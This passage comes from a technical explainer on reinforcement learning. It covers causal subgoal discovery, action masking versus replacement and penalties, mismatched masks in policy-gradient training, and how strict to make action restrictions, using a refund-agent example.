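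In their 2D-Minecraft experiment, three competing methods almost never reached a diamond in the first million steps, so they had little success to learn from. For one of the three, the researchers had removed the useless subgoals by hand. The new method learned much faster, even counting the time it spent discovering the graph. It also did best in Eden, a survival game where the agent has to find food and water and make tools to survive the night. All the methods could choose from the same types of subgoal, so a better set of subgoal types doesn't explain the new method's advantage.

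### Choosing which subgoal to explore next

Many subgoals have nothing to do with the diamond. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025) saves time by ranking the subgoals that the agent already controls. In each round, the agent picks one of these subgoals and adds it to the set whose effects it investigates. It collects data, updates the graph, and trains policies for any subgoals that have become reachable.

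One ranking rule picks the subgoal with the largest expected effect on the final goal. In simplified notation, with $X_i = 1$ if the agent has achieved subgoal $i$ and $X_n$ standing for the final goal, the effect is

$$\mathbb{E}[X_n \mid do(X_i = 1)] - \mathbb{E}[X_n \mid do(X_i = 0)]$$

The agent estimates both terms by running its learned causal model forward for 20 steps. The other rule is meant to find the lowest-cost route to the final goal. It adds the cost of reaching a subgoal to the estimated cost of getting from there to the final goal, as the route-finding algorithm A* does.

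Which rule is better depends on how prerequisites combine. If a pickaxe requires both wood and stone, the agent needs every subgoal that leads to the final goal, and the first rule excludes only the irrelevant ones. If either of two tools is enough to mine a mineral, both have an effect, but the agent needs only one. Under the second rule, the agent doesn't learn to make the other.

Khorasani and colleagues prove bounds on how many environment steps the agent needs. In the table, $n$ is the number of subgoals. In the tree, each subgoal has one prerequisite and is the prerequisite for $b$ others. In the random graph, each earlier subgoal is a prerequisite for each later one with probability $c \log n/(n-1)$, where $c$ is between 0 and 1.

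| Structure | Random choice, at least of order | Ranked choice, at most of order |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | $n^2 b$ | $b \log^2 n$ |
| Random graph | $n^2$ | $n^{4/3 + 2c/3} \log n$ |

The squares arise because each round takes longer than the last, since the agent has to achieve the earlier subgoals in the set again to see what a new one adds. Take a tree with $b = 3$ and four layers, which has 40 subgoals, and put the final goal in the bottom layer. Suppose, for simplicity, that round $k$ takes $k$ units of time. An agent that follows the right path needs four rounds, or $1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10$ units. An agent that picks at random will, on average, work through more than half of the tree first, which is more than 20 rounds, and the first 20 alone take 210 units.

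In the random graph, the advantage depends on how many subgoals lead to the final goal. The expected number of these subgoals is at most $2n^c$, which is 20 for $n = 100$ and $c = 0.5$. As $c$ approaches 1, the graph becomes denser and the bound for the ranked choice approaches $n^2 \log n$, so the theory no longer shows any advantage.

These bounds assume that the agent discovers links without mistakes and estimates a non-zero effect for every subgoal that leads to the final goal. The second assumption is hard to meet early in training. An agent that has never held iron has no data connecting iron with diamonds, so its model may assign iron an effect of zero.

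This may be why ranking helped less in 2D-Minecraft than the bounds suggest. Khorasani and colleagues measured the average computing time until an agent reached a 50% success rate:

| Method | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' method | 352 |
| Two-level learner with all subgoals | 249 |
| Two-level learner with useless subgoals removed by hand | 134 |
| Khorasani and colleagues' method, random choice | 38 |
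| Khorasani and colleagues' method, ranked by effect | 34 |

Ranking saved about 12% of the time. The much larger gap between the new method and the older causal one must come from other changes, including a new algorithm for discovering links. In simulations on random graphs whose structure the researchers controlled, the ranking rules reduced the work required more clearly, especially when links were sparse.

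### When a link is missing or invented

The new discovery algorithm predicts each subgoal from the others and penalises every link it uses, which discourages links that add little. In 2D-Minecraft, it missed 6.0 true links on average and included 6.3 false ones, while the algorithm that Peng and colleagues used missed 4.2 and included 15.6. When Khorasani and colleagues ran their method with each algorithm and a random choice of subgoals, the agent learned faster with the new algorithm. In this game, the benefit of far fewer false links seems to have outweighed the harm of missing a few more true ones.

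A false link in the graph mostly wastes time, because the agent in Khorasani and colleagues' method starts training on a subgoal only after it has investigated all the prerequisites in its graph. But if the agent can't achieve a false prerequisite, it never starts training on the subgoal, and it may never get a diamond if that subgoal leads to one.

The harm from a missing link depends on whether a subgoal's policy can also take basic actions. Peng and colleagues let every subgoal policy do so. If the graph lacks the link from stone to pickaxe, the agent can still gather stone one move at a time, although this takes longer to learn. In Khorasani and colleagues' pseudocode, a policy for a subgoal with prerequisites can call only the prerequisites listed in the graph. Without the link, the pickaxe policy can't call the stone subgoal, so it will probably fail the success test and the agent will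 drop the pickaxe from its hierarchy. If the graph has no links into a subgoal at all, neither method learns to reach it after the initial phase.

Some errors in learning the order of subgoals are harmless. Peng and colleagues' agent sometimes found a direct link from sticks to iron ore, skipping the stone pickaxe in between, but still explored better than competing methods.

Other links can't be detected. Suppose a refund requires a lookup and a verification, and verification itself requires a lookup. The data will never include a verified customer whose account the agent hasn't looked up, so the agent can't learn from it whether the refund depends on the lookup directly. This matters only if the agent can lose an earlier result, for instance when crafting a tool uses up the wood. Khorasani and colleagues assume in their theory that a subgoal, once achieved, stays achieved.

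Both methods also need someone to supply the variables, which must take discrete values. When Khorasani and colleagues hid 20% of the variables in one test, performance fell slightly with ranked choice and more with random choice.

Even a perfect discovered graph leaves out rules that the environment doesn't enforce. If the shop's software pays refunds to unverified customers, the agent will find no link from *verify* to *refund*, and it will have made improper refunds to find this out. These methods therefore suit simulators, and a builder still has to add the rules separately. A search for one route to the goal can also miss other routes that some cases need. If either a refund or an escalation can resolve a case, the cheapest-route rule may stop after learning refunds, although some customers need an escalation.

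### Looking for places where choices matter

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Discovery with Causal Capacity for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, find subgoals without a list of variables or a graph of prerequisites. They let the agent act at random and look for states from which it can end up in many different places, such as crossroads and doorways. Their measure, *causal capacity*, is the entropy of the next state under random actions:

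$$C(s) = -\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s) \log p(s' \mid s)$$

If $m$ next states are equally likely, the capacity is $\log m$. A corridor with two directions has a capacity of $\log 2$, and a crossroads with four has $\log 4$. Yu and colleagues select states with a capacity above $\log 2.5$ in simulated mazes and above $\log 2.8$ in simulated buildings. Both thresholds include junctions with three equally likely exits and exclude corridors. An agent in a continuous space almost never visits the same point twice, so they group nearby points into clusters and count how often each cluster occurs.

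A second model learns from the random journeys which subgoal comes next from any position. The agent gets extra reward for approaching that subgoal. This reward has the potential-based form described for reward machines, so it leaves the best policy unchanged and doesn't forbid any actions. A badly chosen subgoal can slow the agent down but can't make a destination unreachable.

Combined with TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, the method achieved an average success rate at least 25% higher than the other algorithms tested. Training took 5.1 hours, compared with 2.3 for TD3 alone, but only a few minutes of the 5.1 hours went to sampling the random data and finding the subgoals. When the researchers replaced the model that predicts the next subgoal with a rule that picks the nearest one, the agent struggled to complete the task.

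Capacity measures how varied the next state is, whether or not the agent's action causes the variation. On ice where the agent slides in one of four directions regardless of its action, the agent has no influence, but the capacity is $\log 4$, the same as at a crossroads. Yu and colleagues' bounds allow for this, since they only place the best action's influence between zero and the capacity.

The locked door is a problem for this measure too. Random actions open it once in 1,000 tries, so the capacity in front of it is about 0.008 nats, far below $\log 2.5 \approx 0.92$, and the method doesn't mark the door as a subgoal. When random actions can't cover the whole environment, Yu and colleagues train the agent to reach the latest subgoal, then have it explore at random from there. That could bring the agent back to the door more often, but each random action would still have only a 1 in 1,000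 chance of opening it.

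## Enforcing the restriction while the agent learns

Once a builder has a workflow graph, an automaton or a causal graph, a program can list the allowed actions in any state. The builder can enforce that list in three ways. *Masking* removes disallowed actions before the agent chooses. *Replacement* lets the agent propose any action but carries out an allowed one if the proposal is disallowed. A *penalty* leaves the agent's choice unchanged but subtracts from the reward whenever that choice is disallowed.

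Masking and replacement prevent violations from the first episode, but a penalty does not, so it is suitable only when invalid actions do no harm, for instance because the software rejects them. Even then, the agent learns slowly and may unlearn actions it will need later.

### The masked softmax

A policy network usually outputs one number for each action, called a *logit*. The softmax function turns these logits $z_a$ into probabilities. With a mask $m_a(s)$, which is 1 for allowed actions and 0 for the others, the formula becomes

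$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{m_a(s)\,e^{z_a(s)}}{\sum_b m_b(s)\,e^{z_b(s)}}$$

Programmers usually get the same result by replacing the logits of disallowed actions with a huge negative number, such as $-10^8$. But if the mask disallows every action, all logits become equal, and the softmax gives every action the same positive probability. The program needs a rule for such states. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* falls back on the least risky actions when none meets its safety threshold.

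Suppose the refund agent is on the account page and has not yet verified the customer. Its four actions have equal logits, and the mask blocks *refund*. The agent picks *verify*, and the episode earns a reward of 1. A policy-gradient algorithm then changes each logit in proportion to the reward times the derivative of the chosen action's log-probability with respect to that logit. The derivative is 1 − *p* for the chosen action and −*p* for each of the others, where *p* is the probability of the action whose logit is being changed. The numbers come from *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2022), which uses unnamed actions.

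| | Verify | Check | Refund | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without a mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Change in logit without a mask | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Probability with the mask | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Change in logit with the mask | +0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

With the mask, the update leaves the logit for *refund* unchanged. Huang and Ontañón show that this update is still a correct policy gradient. The policy gradient theorem applies to any policy whose probabilities are differentiable functions of its parameters. If the agent samples actions from such a policy, the average update points in the direction that increases expected reward fastest. The masked policy qualifies because, in any given state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable.

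The theorem gives no protection against a wrong mask, such as one that blocks *escalate*.

In Q-learning, which has no softmax to mask, the agent picks the allowed action with the highest estimated value. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) also restrict the update to the values of actions allowed in the next state. Otherwise, the estimate could depend on the value of an action the agent never tries, and no experience would correct that value.

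### Using the same mask in the update

The theorem requires that the agent sample its actions from the same distribution that the update differentiates. A programmer can easily break this requirement by applying the mask when the agent chooses an action but not when computing the update. Suppose every allowed action earns a reward of 1, so the agent has nothing to learn. The correct update, averaged over the three allowed actions, is zero for every logit. The mismatched update raises the three allowed logits by 0.083 each and lowers *refund* by 0.25, although the agent never tried a refund. Most algorithms first subtract an estimate of the average reward, which would remove the error on average if the estimate were exact, but it rarely is during training.

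Huang and Ontañón trained agents with this mistake in µRTS, a small strategy game in which a worker harvests resources. The agents scored as well as correctly masked ones on most maps, and better on the smallest, so a good score does not rule out mismatched masks. But their policies changed far more from one update to the next, and on the largest map they took 49% of the training run to solve the task, compared with 18% for correctly masked agents.

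The mistake has a further effect in algorithms such as PPO, which use each batch of experience for several updates. These algorithms weight each action by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability when the agent chose it, and they limit the ratio's influence outside a range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. The ratio should start at 1, but if the stored probability is 1/3 (with the mask) and the new one is 1/4 (without it), the ratio starts at 0.75. When the ratio is below 0.8, the gradient is zero for actions that did worse than average, so the agent would then learn only from actions that did better than average.

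The same problem arises when developers train language models, whose actions are *tokens*, or pieces of words. Developers often sample only from the most likely tokens. *Top-p* sampling, for example, keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. This truncation works like a mask, except that the model's own probabilities determine it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report on an open language model, warns that truncating only during sampling "violates the principles of importance sampling and destabilizes training". DeepSeek's developers save the truncation mask whenever the model samples a token and apply it to the model they are training. They cannot recompute the mask later because each update changes which tokens are most likely. A program can recompute a workflow mask if it has stored the workflow state and the rules have not changed.

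Developers can also avoid the problem by not truncating during training, as in the experiments of *Stale but Stable* (2026). *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) surveyed training software and published recipes, and found that 7 of the 55 that disclosed their sampling settings left such a mismatch uncorrected. It also cites runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model in which the final entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability, was 3.63 with uncorrected truncation, 0.54 with the correction and 0.69 without top-p truncation. The uncorrected run already used probability ratios, so they are no substitute for matching the masks.

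### Which action gets the credit after a replacement

Masking requires a learning algorithm that accepts masks and a program that checks every action in the current state. Replacement works with any learning algorithm, and the program only has to check the proposed action and supply one safe alternative. That alternative can be a fixed harmless action, the least risky action, or the allowed action with the highest estimated value.

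The builder must also decide what the agent should learn from the result. Suppose the agent proposes a refund before verification, the program verifies the customer instead, and the episode later earns a reward of 1. The learner can record this step in four ways:

| Record | Action that gets the credit | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | refund | 1 |
| Proposal with penalty | refund | 1 minus a penalty |
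| Substitute | verify | 1 |
| Both | refund, and separately verify | 1 minus a penalty, and 1 |

Krasowski and colleagues compared these records on a simulated drone that had to hold its position, using five learning algorithms with ten runs each. Crediting the agent's proposed action and adding a penalty gave the highest reward and needed the fewest interventions. When actions were replaced, crediting the substitute action made performance worse, most clearly with PPO.

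PPO assumes that the current policy chose the action it learns from, but the policy did not choose the action that the program substitutes for an invalid proposal. Crediting the proposal instead satisfies the assumption, because the learner can treat the program as part of the environment. In that environment, proposing a refund to an unverified customer leads to a verification. Without a penalty, however, the agent has little reason to stop proposing such refunds and comes to rely on the program. The penalty can be small because the program has already prevented the violation.

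*Off-policy* algorithms such as Q-learning can learn from actions that the current policy didn't choose, so they can also assign the reward to the substitute action. Alshiekh and colleagues did this with their shields. Krasowski and colleagues recommend training on the proposed action with a penalty where possible, and on the substitute only with off-policy algorithms.

In Krasowski and colleagues' drone experiments, replacement did better than masking on average. Most of the algorithms chose from a continuous range of actions, and the mask could only shrink that range to a smaller box with the same centre, which can exclude safe actions. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) tested more flexible masks on a similar drone task, and two of them tied with replacement for the highest reward. A workflow usually has a fixed list of actions, and Krasowski and colleagues found masking easy to implement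 and effective for such lists. Masking is therefore the natural default for a workflow, and replacement is the alternative when the algorithm can't accept a mask or checking every action takes too long.

### Why penalties scale badly

In µRTS, the agent must choose a unit to command by picking its map square, and usually only two squares hold a unit it can use. A random pick is valid one time in 8 on the smallest map and one time in 288 on the largest. Huang and Ontañón tried four penalties, from 0 to 1 per invalid action. The table shows average scores at the end of training. A score of 40 counts as solving the task.

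| Map | Masking | Best of the four penalties | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

The size of the penalty was hard to set. With no penalty, the agent on the largest map wasted about 198 of its 200 actions on squares without a usable unit. A penalty of 1 taught the agent to avoid invalid actions, but the agent also stopped exploring and scored zero even on the smallest map.

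Some developers penalize invalid actions because they can't compute a mask in advance. In structural engineering, for example, checking whether one change to a design is allowed may take a long simulation. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026) argue in *Confessions of a Masked MDP* that a penalty is a poor way to learn such a mask. An action's validity in a given state doesn't change, so one attempt should be enough to learn it, but a penalty mixes this information with noisy rewards that the agent must average over many attempts.

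One paper studies agents that learn the mask directly. It assumes that an action is valid when a weighted sum of $d$ known features is positive, and that each attempt reveals the exact sum. Each informative attempt provides one linear equation for the $d$ unknown weights, so an agent that avoids actions it can already predict are invalid makes at most $d$ invalid attempts. With 20 features, the limit is 20, even if the task has millions of combinations of state and action. Real software often returns only "invalid", not the exact sum, so an agent would normally need more attempts.

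When and where the agent makes these attempts also matters because, in the model of Reboul and colleagues, an invalid action ends the episode. A mistake therefore loses all the reward at the first step but very little at the last. An agent that always tries the most promising unknown action may keep testing at the start of the episode. Their second algorithm instead plans its tests for steps where a mistake loses less reward.

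### How unmasked training suppresses valid actions

Suppose an agent walks down a corridor toward a staircase. The action *descend* does nothing in the corridor, so whenever the agent tries it there, it wastes a step and the learning update makes *descend* less likely. The network uses the same parameters for both places, so the update also makes the action less likely at the staircase, where the agent needs it. By the time the agent gets there, it may almost never choose *descend*. Zabounidis and colleagues call this *valid action suppression*.

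Their analysis assumes that the logit of action $a$ in state $s$ is $z_a(s) = \phi(s)^\top w_a$. Here $\phi(s)$ is a fixed list of features that all actions share, and $w_a$ is a list of learned weights for action $a$. In a neural network, $\phi(s)$ corresponds to the layer just before the output. The *advantage* $A(s,a)$ is how much better action $a$ does in state $s$ than the policy's average. With learning rate $\eta$, the average update is

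$$\Delta w_a = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[\pi(a \mid s)\,A(s,a)\,\phi(s)\big]$$

Let $s^*$ be a state that the agent has not yet visited and in which $a$ is valid. Zabounidis and colleagues state two conditions for suppression:

1. In every state visited so far, $a$ is invalid and worse than the best valid action by some margin.
2. The features of $s^*$ overlap with those of the visited states, so that $\phi(s^*)^\top\,\mathbb{E}_s[c(s)\,\phi(s)] > 0$, where $c(s) = \pi(a \mid s)\,|A(s,a)|$.

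Each update then lowers the logit of $a$ at $s^*$ by $\eta$ times the quantity in the second condition. Let $K$ be the sum of these reductions. If all $n$ actions started out equally likely at $s^*$, then

$$\pi(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K}}{n}$$

The proof uses the fact that the changes to all $n$ logits in a state add up to zero, because the average advantage under the policy is zero. When the logit for $a$ falls by a total of $K$, the other logits rise by a total of $K$. Since the exponential function is convex, the denominator of the softmax can't fall below its starting value, while the numerator for $a$ shrinks by a factor of $e^{-K}$. With 43 actions, the starting probability is 0.023, and a total reduction of $K = 5.5$ brings the probability of $a$ below 0.0001.

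For example, suppose the features of the corridor and the staircase overlap, so that an update that lowers the logit by 0.01 in the corridor also lowers it by 0.008 at the staircase. After about 690 such updates, $K = 5.5$.

The proof needs a slightly stronger first condition than the one stated, because an update lowers an action's logit only if the action does worse than the policy's average. An action can be worse than the best alternative without being worse than average. An invalid action that only wastes a step usually meets the stronger condition, because it leaves the agent in the same position one step later and discounting makes any positive future reward worth slightly less.

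The bound is exponential in $K$, not in the number of updates. Because $c(s)$ contains $\pi(a \mid s)$, each update gets smaller as the agent chooses the action less often, and $K$ grows more slowly.

A common way to keep actions available is an *entropy bonus*, an extra reward for spreading probability over many actions. Zabounidis and colleagues prove that the bonus puts a floor under the probability of $a$:

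$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{r_{\max}}{\beta(1-\gamma)}\right)$$

$r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\beta$ is the weight of the bonus and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $r_{\max} = 1$ and the settings Zabounidis and colleagues use for their largest network, $\beta = 0.002$ and $\gamma = 0.999$, the floor is $e^{-500{,}000}$, which is too small to be useful in practice. In the published version of the paper, they call the bonus "reactive rather than preventive" because it has no direct effect in a state until the agent has visited that state.

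Masking prevents this suppression. An invalid action has probability zero and gets no gradient, so updates from the corridor don't lower the logit of *descend*. The mismatched update described above brings the problem back, because it lowers the logit of *refund* in a state where the mask blocks that action.

### Suppression in Craftax and MiniHack

Zabounidis and colleagues tested this in Craftax, a survival game with nine floors and 43 actions, of which only five to eight are usually valid. *Descend* works only on a ladder leading down, and only after the agent has killed at least eight monsters on that floor. Invalid actions have no effect and carry no penalty, so the suppression does not depend on explicit punishment. The researchers trained PPO agents with three kinds of network for a billion steps, with four runs for each setting. They also used a MiniHack task with 11 actions, in which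 the agent crosses a series of rooms and must open doors.

Without a mask, the probability of *descend* in states where it was valid fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. It stayed below 0.01 for over 100 million frames, which kept the agent from reaching deeper floors. Early in training, the agent chose a valid action in fewer than 15% of steps. In MiniHack, the probability of opening an adjacent closed door fell from 0.09 to below 0.001. With masks, both probabilities stayed between about 0.5 and 1.

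The unmasked agent recovered once it had visited staircases often enough to learn what *descend* does there. With the largest network, its final return in Craftax was 43.9, compared with 45.6 for the masked agent. In Craftax-Classic, a simpler version with only one floor, the unmasked agent with this network scored slightly higher than the masked one, 19.2 to 18.9. Suppression mainly slows training, so masking matters most when training is too short for the agent to recover.

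### What the agent does without its mask

A masked agent can do well without ever learning which actions are valid. Suppose that after training, the refund agent's logits for an unverified customer are 3 for *verify* and 0 for both *check* and *close*. With the mask, it verifies 91% of the time. The mask prevents direct updates to the *refund* logit in this state, but learning to refund verified customers may have raised it through shared parameters. If it has reached 4, the agent would refund an unverified customer 71% of the time without the mask.

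The lack of updates also leaves invalid actions with higher scores than poor valid ones. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) points out that training lowers the score of a valid action that turns out badly but doesn't change the score of a masked action.

In Craftax, the masked agent's network still gave *descend* a probability of about 0.3 to 0.5 in states where that action was invalid. Without its mask, the agent scored −0.9. The game subtracts 0.1 for each health point lost, so an agent that achieved nothing and lost nine health points would get this score. In MiniHack, masked agents scored 0.9 to 1.0 with the mask and 0.1 to 0.3 without it.

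Huang and Ontañón's agents did better after their masks were removed, keeping between 43% and 84% of their score. Those masks covered only the choice of which units to command and which to attack, so the agents still had to learn by trial and error which directions and other details were valid. The Craftax mask covered every action and even blocked steps into lava. This difference may explain part of the gap.

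### Learning to predict validity

Zabounidis and colleagues reduce this dependence with a *validity classifier*. For each action, they add an output to the network that predicts from the shared features whether the action is valid. During training, the real validity check provides the mask and the classifier's training labels. When the check is no longer available, the agent uses the classifier's predictions as its mask.

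Because few actions are valid in any state, a classifier can be right most of the time by always predicting "invalid". The researchers therefore give more weight to errors that would have a larger effect on the agent's choices. With the largest network, this weighting gave a Craftax score of 43.2 with predicted masks, compared with 21.2 for a standard loss that focuses on hard examples but ignores their effect on the policy. The table shows average Craftax returns.

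| Network | No mask | Real mask | Real mask and classifier | Trained with mask, used without | Trained with both, used with predicted mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 26.9 | 30.4 | 28.7 | −0.9 | 28.6 |
| Recurrent | 36.7 | 38.3 | 38.1 | −0.9 | 36.4 |
| Hybrid (largest) | 43.9 | 45.6 | 48.8 | −0.9 | 43.2 |

The classifier seems to improve the largest network even when the real mask is available, raising its score from 45.6 to 48.8. This gain is uncertain because the two smaller networks scored slightly lower with the classifier, and the largest network's training returns ended between about 43 and 46 for every classifier weight the researchers tried.

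The evidence that the classifier removes the dependence is stronger. With predicted masks, all three networks score about as well as unmasked agents, or slightly better. They do not keep the full advantage of masked training, because the policy was trained with perfect masks and must act with imperfect ones. In a separate test, an agent trained with the classifier but no mask did equally well with predicted masks. It learned more slowly at first but caught up by 400 million frames.

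### When the validity check will be unavailable in use

A team may have a validity check during training but not afterwards. A simulator, for example, can report whether a robot's gripper is holding a part, while the real robot may have no sensor for this. The team should then test the agent without the check before relying on any score. Stable-Baselines3's *Maskable PPO*, a ready-made implementation of masking, applies masks automatically during training, but the user has to supply them when the trained agent acts. The library also has separate evaluation functions for masked agents. A high score from those functions is weak evidence that an agent will perform well without a mask.

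If invalid actions only waste time and training takes little compute, the simplest choice is to train without a mask, since the final score is about the same. Training with a mask and a classifier makes more sense when the training budget is small, or when the team wants to inspect and correct the agent's predictions of which actions are valid. A team that has already trained with a mask alone should not simply switch it off.

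The team should also measure the classifier's errors on each rare action separately. The classifiers in Craftax were 99% accurate, but with 43 predictions per state, they still averaged 0.43 errors per state. A classifier that always rejected *descend* could be almost as accurate overall, but the agent would never leave the first floor.

Rules that protect people need more than a predicted mask. If the refund shop's identity service goes down, the program should block refunds until the service returns, rather than let the agent guess whether a customer is verified. It should leave *escalate* available so that a human can handle the case.

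## Choosing how strict the restriction should be

A trained agent can fall short of the best possible policy for two reasons. The restriction may exclude that policy, and the agent may not yet have learned the best policy that the restriction permits. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average return of the agent's policy $\pi$, $J^*$ the best return any policy can achieve, and $J^*_C$ the best return a permitted policy can achieve. The total shortfall is then

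$$J^* - J(\pi) = \underbrace{J^* - J^*_C}_{\text{restriction cost}} + \underbrace{J^*_C - J(\pi)}_{\text{learning gap}}$$

More training can shrink the learning gap but doesn't affect the restriction cost. Tightening a restriction can raise the restriction cost but never lower it. Tightening usually narrows the learning gap, because the agent has fewer sequences to try. An exception is the rule in Chen's grid that lengthened a route from three moves to nine, which probably made the goal harder to find.

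The table shows both parts for the refund agent before any training, when it chooses at random among the allowed actions.

| Restriction | Restriction cost | Learning gap | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 0 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| Full graph | 0 | 0.917 | 0.917 |
| Graph without the escalate edge | 0.020 | 0.858 | 0.878 |

The incomplete graph is better at first. The full graph becomes better once its learning gap exceeds the incomplete graph's by less than 0.02, so the choice between them depends on how long the agent will train.

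Li, Ju and Shroff (2023), in *Achieving Sample and Computational Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Action Space Reduction*, prove a bound with the same two parts for agents that treat similar actions as one group. The error from ignoring differences within a group does not depend on the amount of data. The estimation error grows roughly with $\sqrt{g/K}$, where $g$ is the number of groups and $K$ the number of samples, so doubling the groups requires about twice as many samples to keep the same estimation error. Fine distinctions help only when data are plentiful, which is a reason to start strict and loosen later.

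Some theoretical guarantees cover only the learning gap. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Tighter Regret Bounds for Contextual Action-Set Reinforcement Learning*, study agents whose available actions change between episodes, as when a robot arm loses the use of a joint. They measure regret against the best policy for the actions available in that episode, so a refund agent that can never escalate could have zero regret and still fail every escalation case. Their worst-case bound grows with the square root of the product of the number of states and the number of actions, so cutting the number of actions to a quarter halves it. The bound also holds if the available actions follow a schedule fixed in advance, because the agent's knowledge of the environment carries over. This means a builder using their algorithm can loosen a restriction without making the agent start learning from scratch.

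### Masks that follow rules of thumb

*Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (Stappert, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) used masks to make agents follow experts' advice, so the masks removed valid actions as well as invalid ones. In one task, an agent had to keep a company's electricity load below 1.24 units by switching off the air conditioning. The law allowed three switch-offs in a day of 96 periods. The agent learned whether it had succeeded only at the end of the day. The mask permitted a switch-off only if the forecast load reached a certain level. The table shows the percentage of days on which the trained agent succeeded.

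| Standard deviation of forecast error | No mask | Level 0.6 | Level 0.8 | Level 1.0 | Level 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 56 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 23 | 31 | 61 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 34 |

An agent choosing at random uses up its three switch-offs for the day in about six periods. With perfect forecasts, even the strictest mask never blocks a switch-off that is needed, because it permits one at every load above 1.2 and only loads of 1.24 or more need one. With the largest forecast errors, the same mask blocks a switch-off 46% of the time when the load is exactly at the limit. The strictest mask still did best, because agents with looser masks learned so little.

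In a second task, the agent ordered stock for a warehouse. One mask kept its orders close to the amount recommended by a common rule, which is to order enough to bring stock up to a fixed level. The other kept its orders from falling below that amount. The rule approaches the optimum as lost sales become more expensive. When a lost sale cost the same as storing an item for one period, and delivery times varied, the masks raised the average cost from 3.27 to 3.56 and 3.79. When a lost sale cost four times as much, which brought the rule closer to the optimum, the masks lowered the average cost from 8.31 to 7.93 and 8.11.

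Some advice can be enforced without ruling out the best solution. In a car factory's paint shop, where each colour change is expensive, it is provably optimal to take a car of the current colour from the buffer whenever one is ready. With the largest buffer, an agent whose masks enforced this and similar moves needed about half as many colour changes as an unmasked agent. One of the masks enforced a move that Stappert and colleagues could not prove optimal, but adding that mask also generally helped.

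### Letting the agent leave the graph occasionally

Suppose the shop keeps the graph without the escalate edge but sometimes lets the agent ignore it. At each step, the agent has a 6% chance of picking at random from all six actions. Otherwise, it picks at random from the actions the graph allows. After an escalation, the graph allows only *close*.

Each action gets a probability of 1% from the random picks. The agent therefore takes the right action with probability $0.94 + 0.01 = 0.95$ where the graph allows only that action, and $0.47 + 0.01 = 0.48$ where it allows two. It escalates after the check with probability 0.01. The two paths then have these probabilities:

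$$\text{refund: } 0.95^2 \times 0.48^3 \approx 0.0998 \qquad \text{escalation: } 0.95^2 \times 0.48^2 \times 0.01 \approx 0.0021$$

The table compares this with other options.

| Restriction | Refund path, in a refund case | Escalation path, in an escalation case | Average wait for the first escalation success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete graph, always enforced | 1 in 8 | never | never |
| Incomplete graph, 6% random actions | 1 in 10 | 1 in 481 | 24,000 episodes |
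| Incomplete graph, 27% random actions | 1 in 24 | 1 in 220 | 11,000 episodes |
| Full graph | 1 in 12 | 1 in 12 | 600 episodes |

Loosening the graph does little harm on ordinary refunds and makes escalation possible, but the agent finds escalation 40 times sooner if the missing edge is added. Raising the rate of random actions can't make up this difference. Even at the best rate, about 27%, the agent needs 220 escalation cases on average to find it, and it fails more often on everything else. Random actions are therefore useful mainly when an edge is missing and nobody suspects it.

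The random picks also break rules that matter. The agent refunds an unverified customer in the first two steps of almost 2% of episodes, or about 470 times before the first successful escalation. The builder can make this one rule absolute and leave the rest of the restriction loose by excluding *refund* from the random picks until the agent has verified the customer. The agent then finds the escalation path about once in 478 cases, slightly more often than before.

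The timing of the loosening also matters. Suppose the agent learns the refund path under the strict graph before it starts taking random actions 6% of the time. It then reaches the end of the check in most episodes, and its chance of completing the escalation path is $0.95^4 \times 0.01$, or 1 in 123. The average wait, counted from the loosening, falls to about 6,100 episodes.

*A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Tholl, El-Mezouar and Al Mallah, 2025) tested gradual loosening in CAGE Challenge 2, the network-defence simulation described earlier. A partly trained agent served as a teacher, and the mask multiplied the probability of every action the teacher did not recommend by a factor $c$. In one version, $c$ started at 0 and rose by 0.25 at each training interval. In another, it stayed at 0 for four intervals and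 then jumped to 1. Both versions did well early but lost reward when the teacher's influence ended. The gradual version gave the best balance. Its reward began at about 50 and fell no lower than about 40 during the handover.

The teacher can also be used without masking, through an extra training signal that directly rewards imitation. With this signal, the agent reached the teacher's level by about episode 20, compared with episode 110 for an agent without a teacher. The unaided agent had caught up by episode 180, so the benefit was faster learning. Adding a bonus for following the teacher to the environment's reward made no noticeable difference.

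A penalty can also make a restriction soft. *VAM* (2026), a study of action masks in chess, notes that the best policy never leaves the mask if the penalty is unlimited. With a smaller penalty, leaving the mask can be worthwhile. If the refund agent lost 0.3 reward for each step outside the graph, it could still learn to escalate, since a successful escalation would earn 0.7 in total. This works only if the episode continues after the violation. In *VAM*, an action outside the mask ends the episode, so under that rule the refund agent could never discover that escalating works.

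### Shields that tolerate some risk

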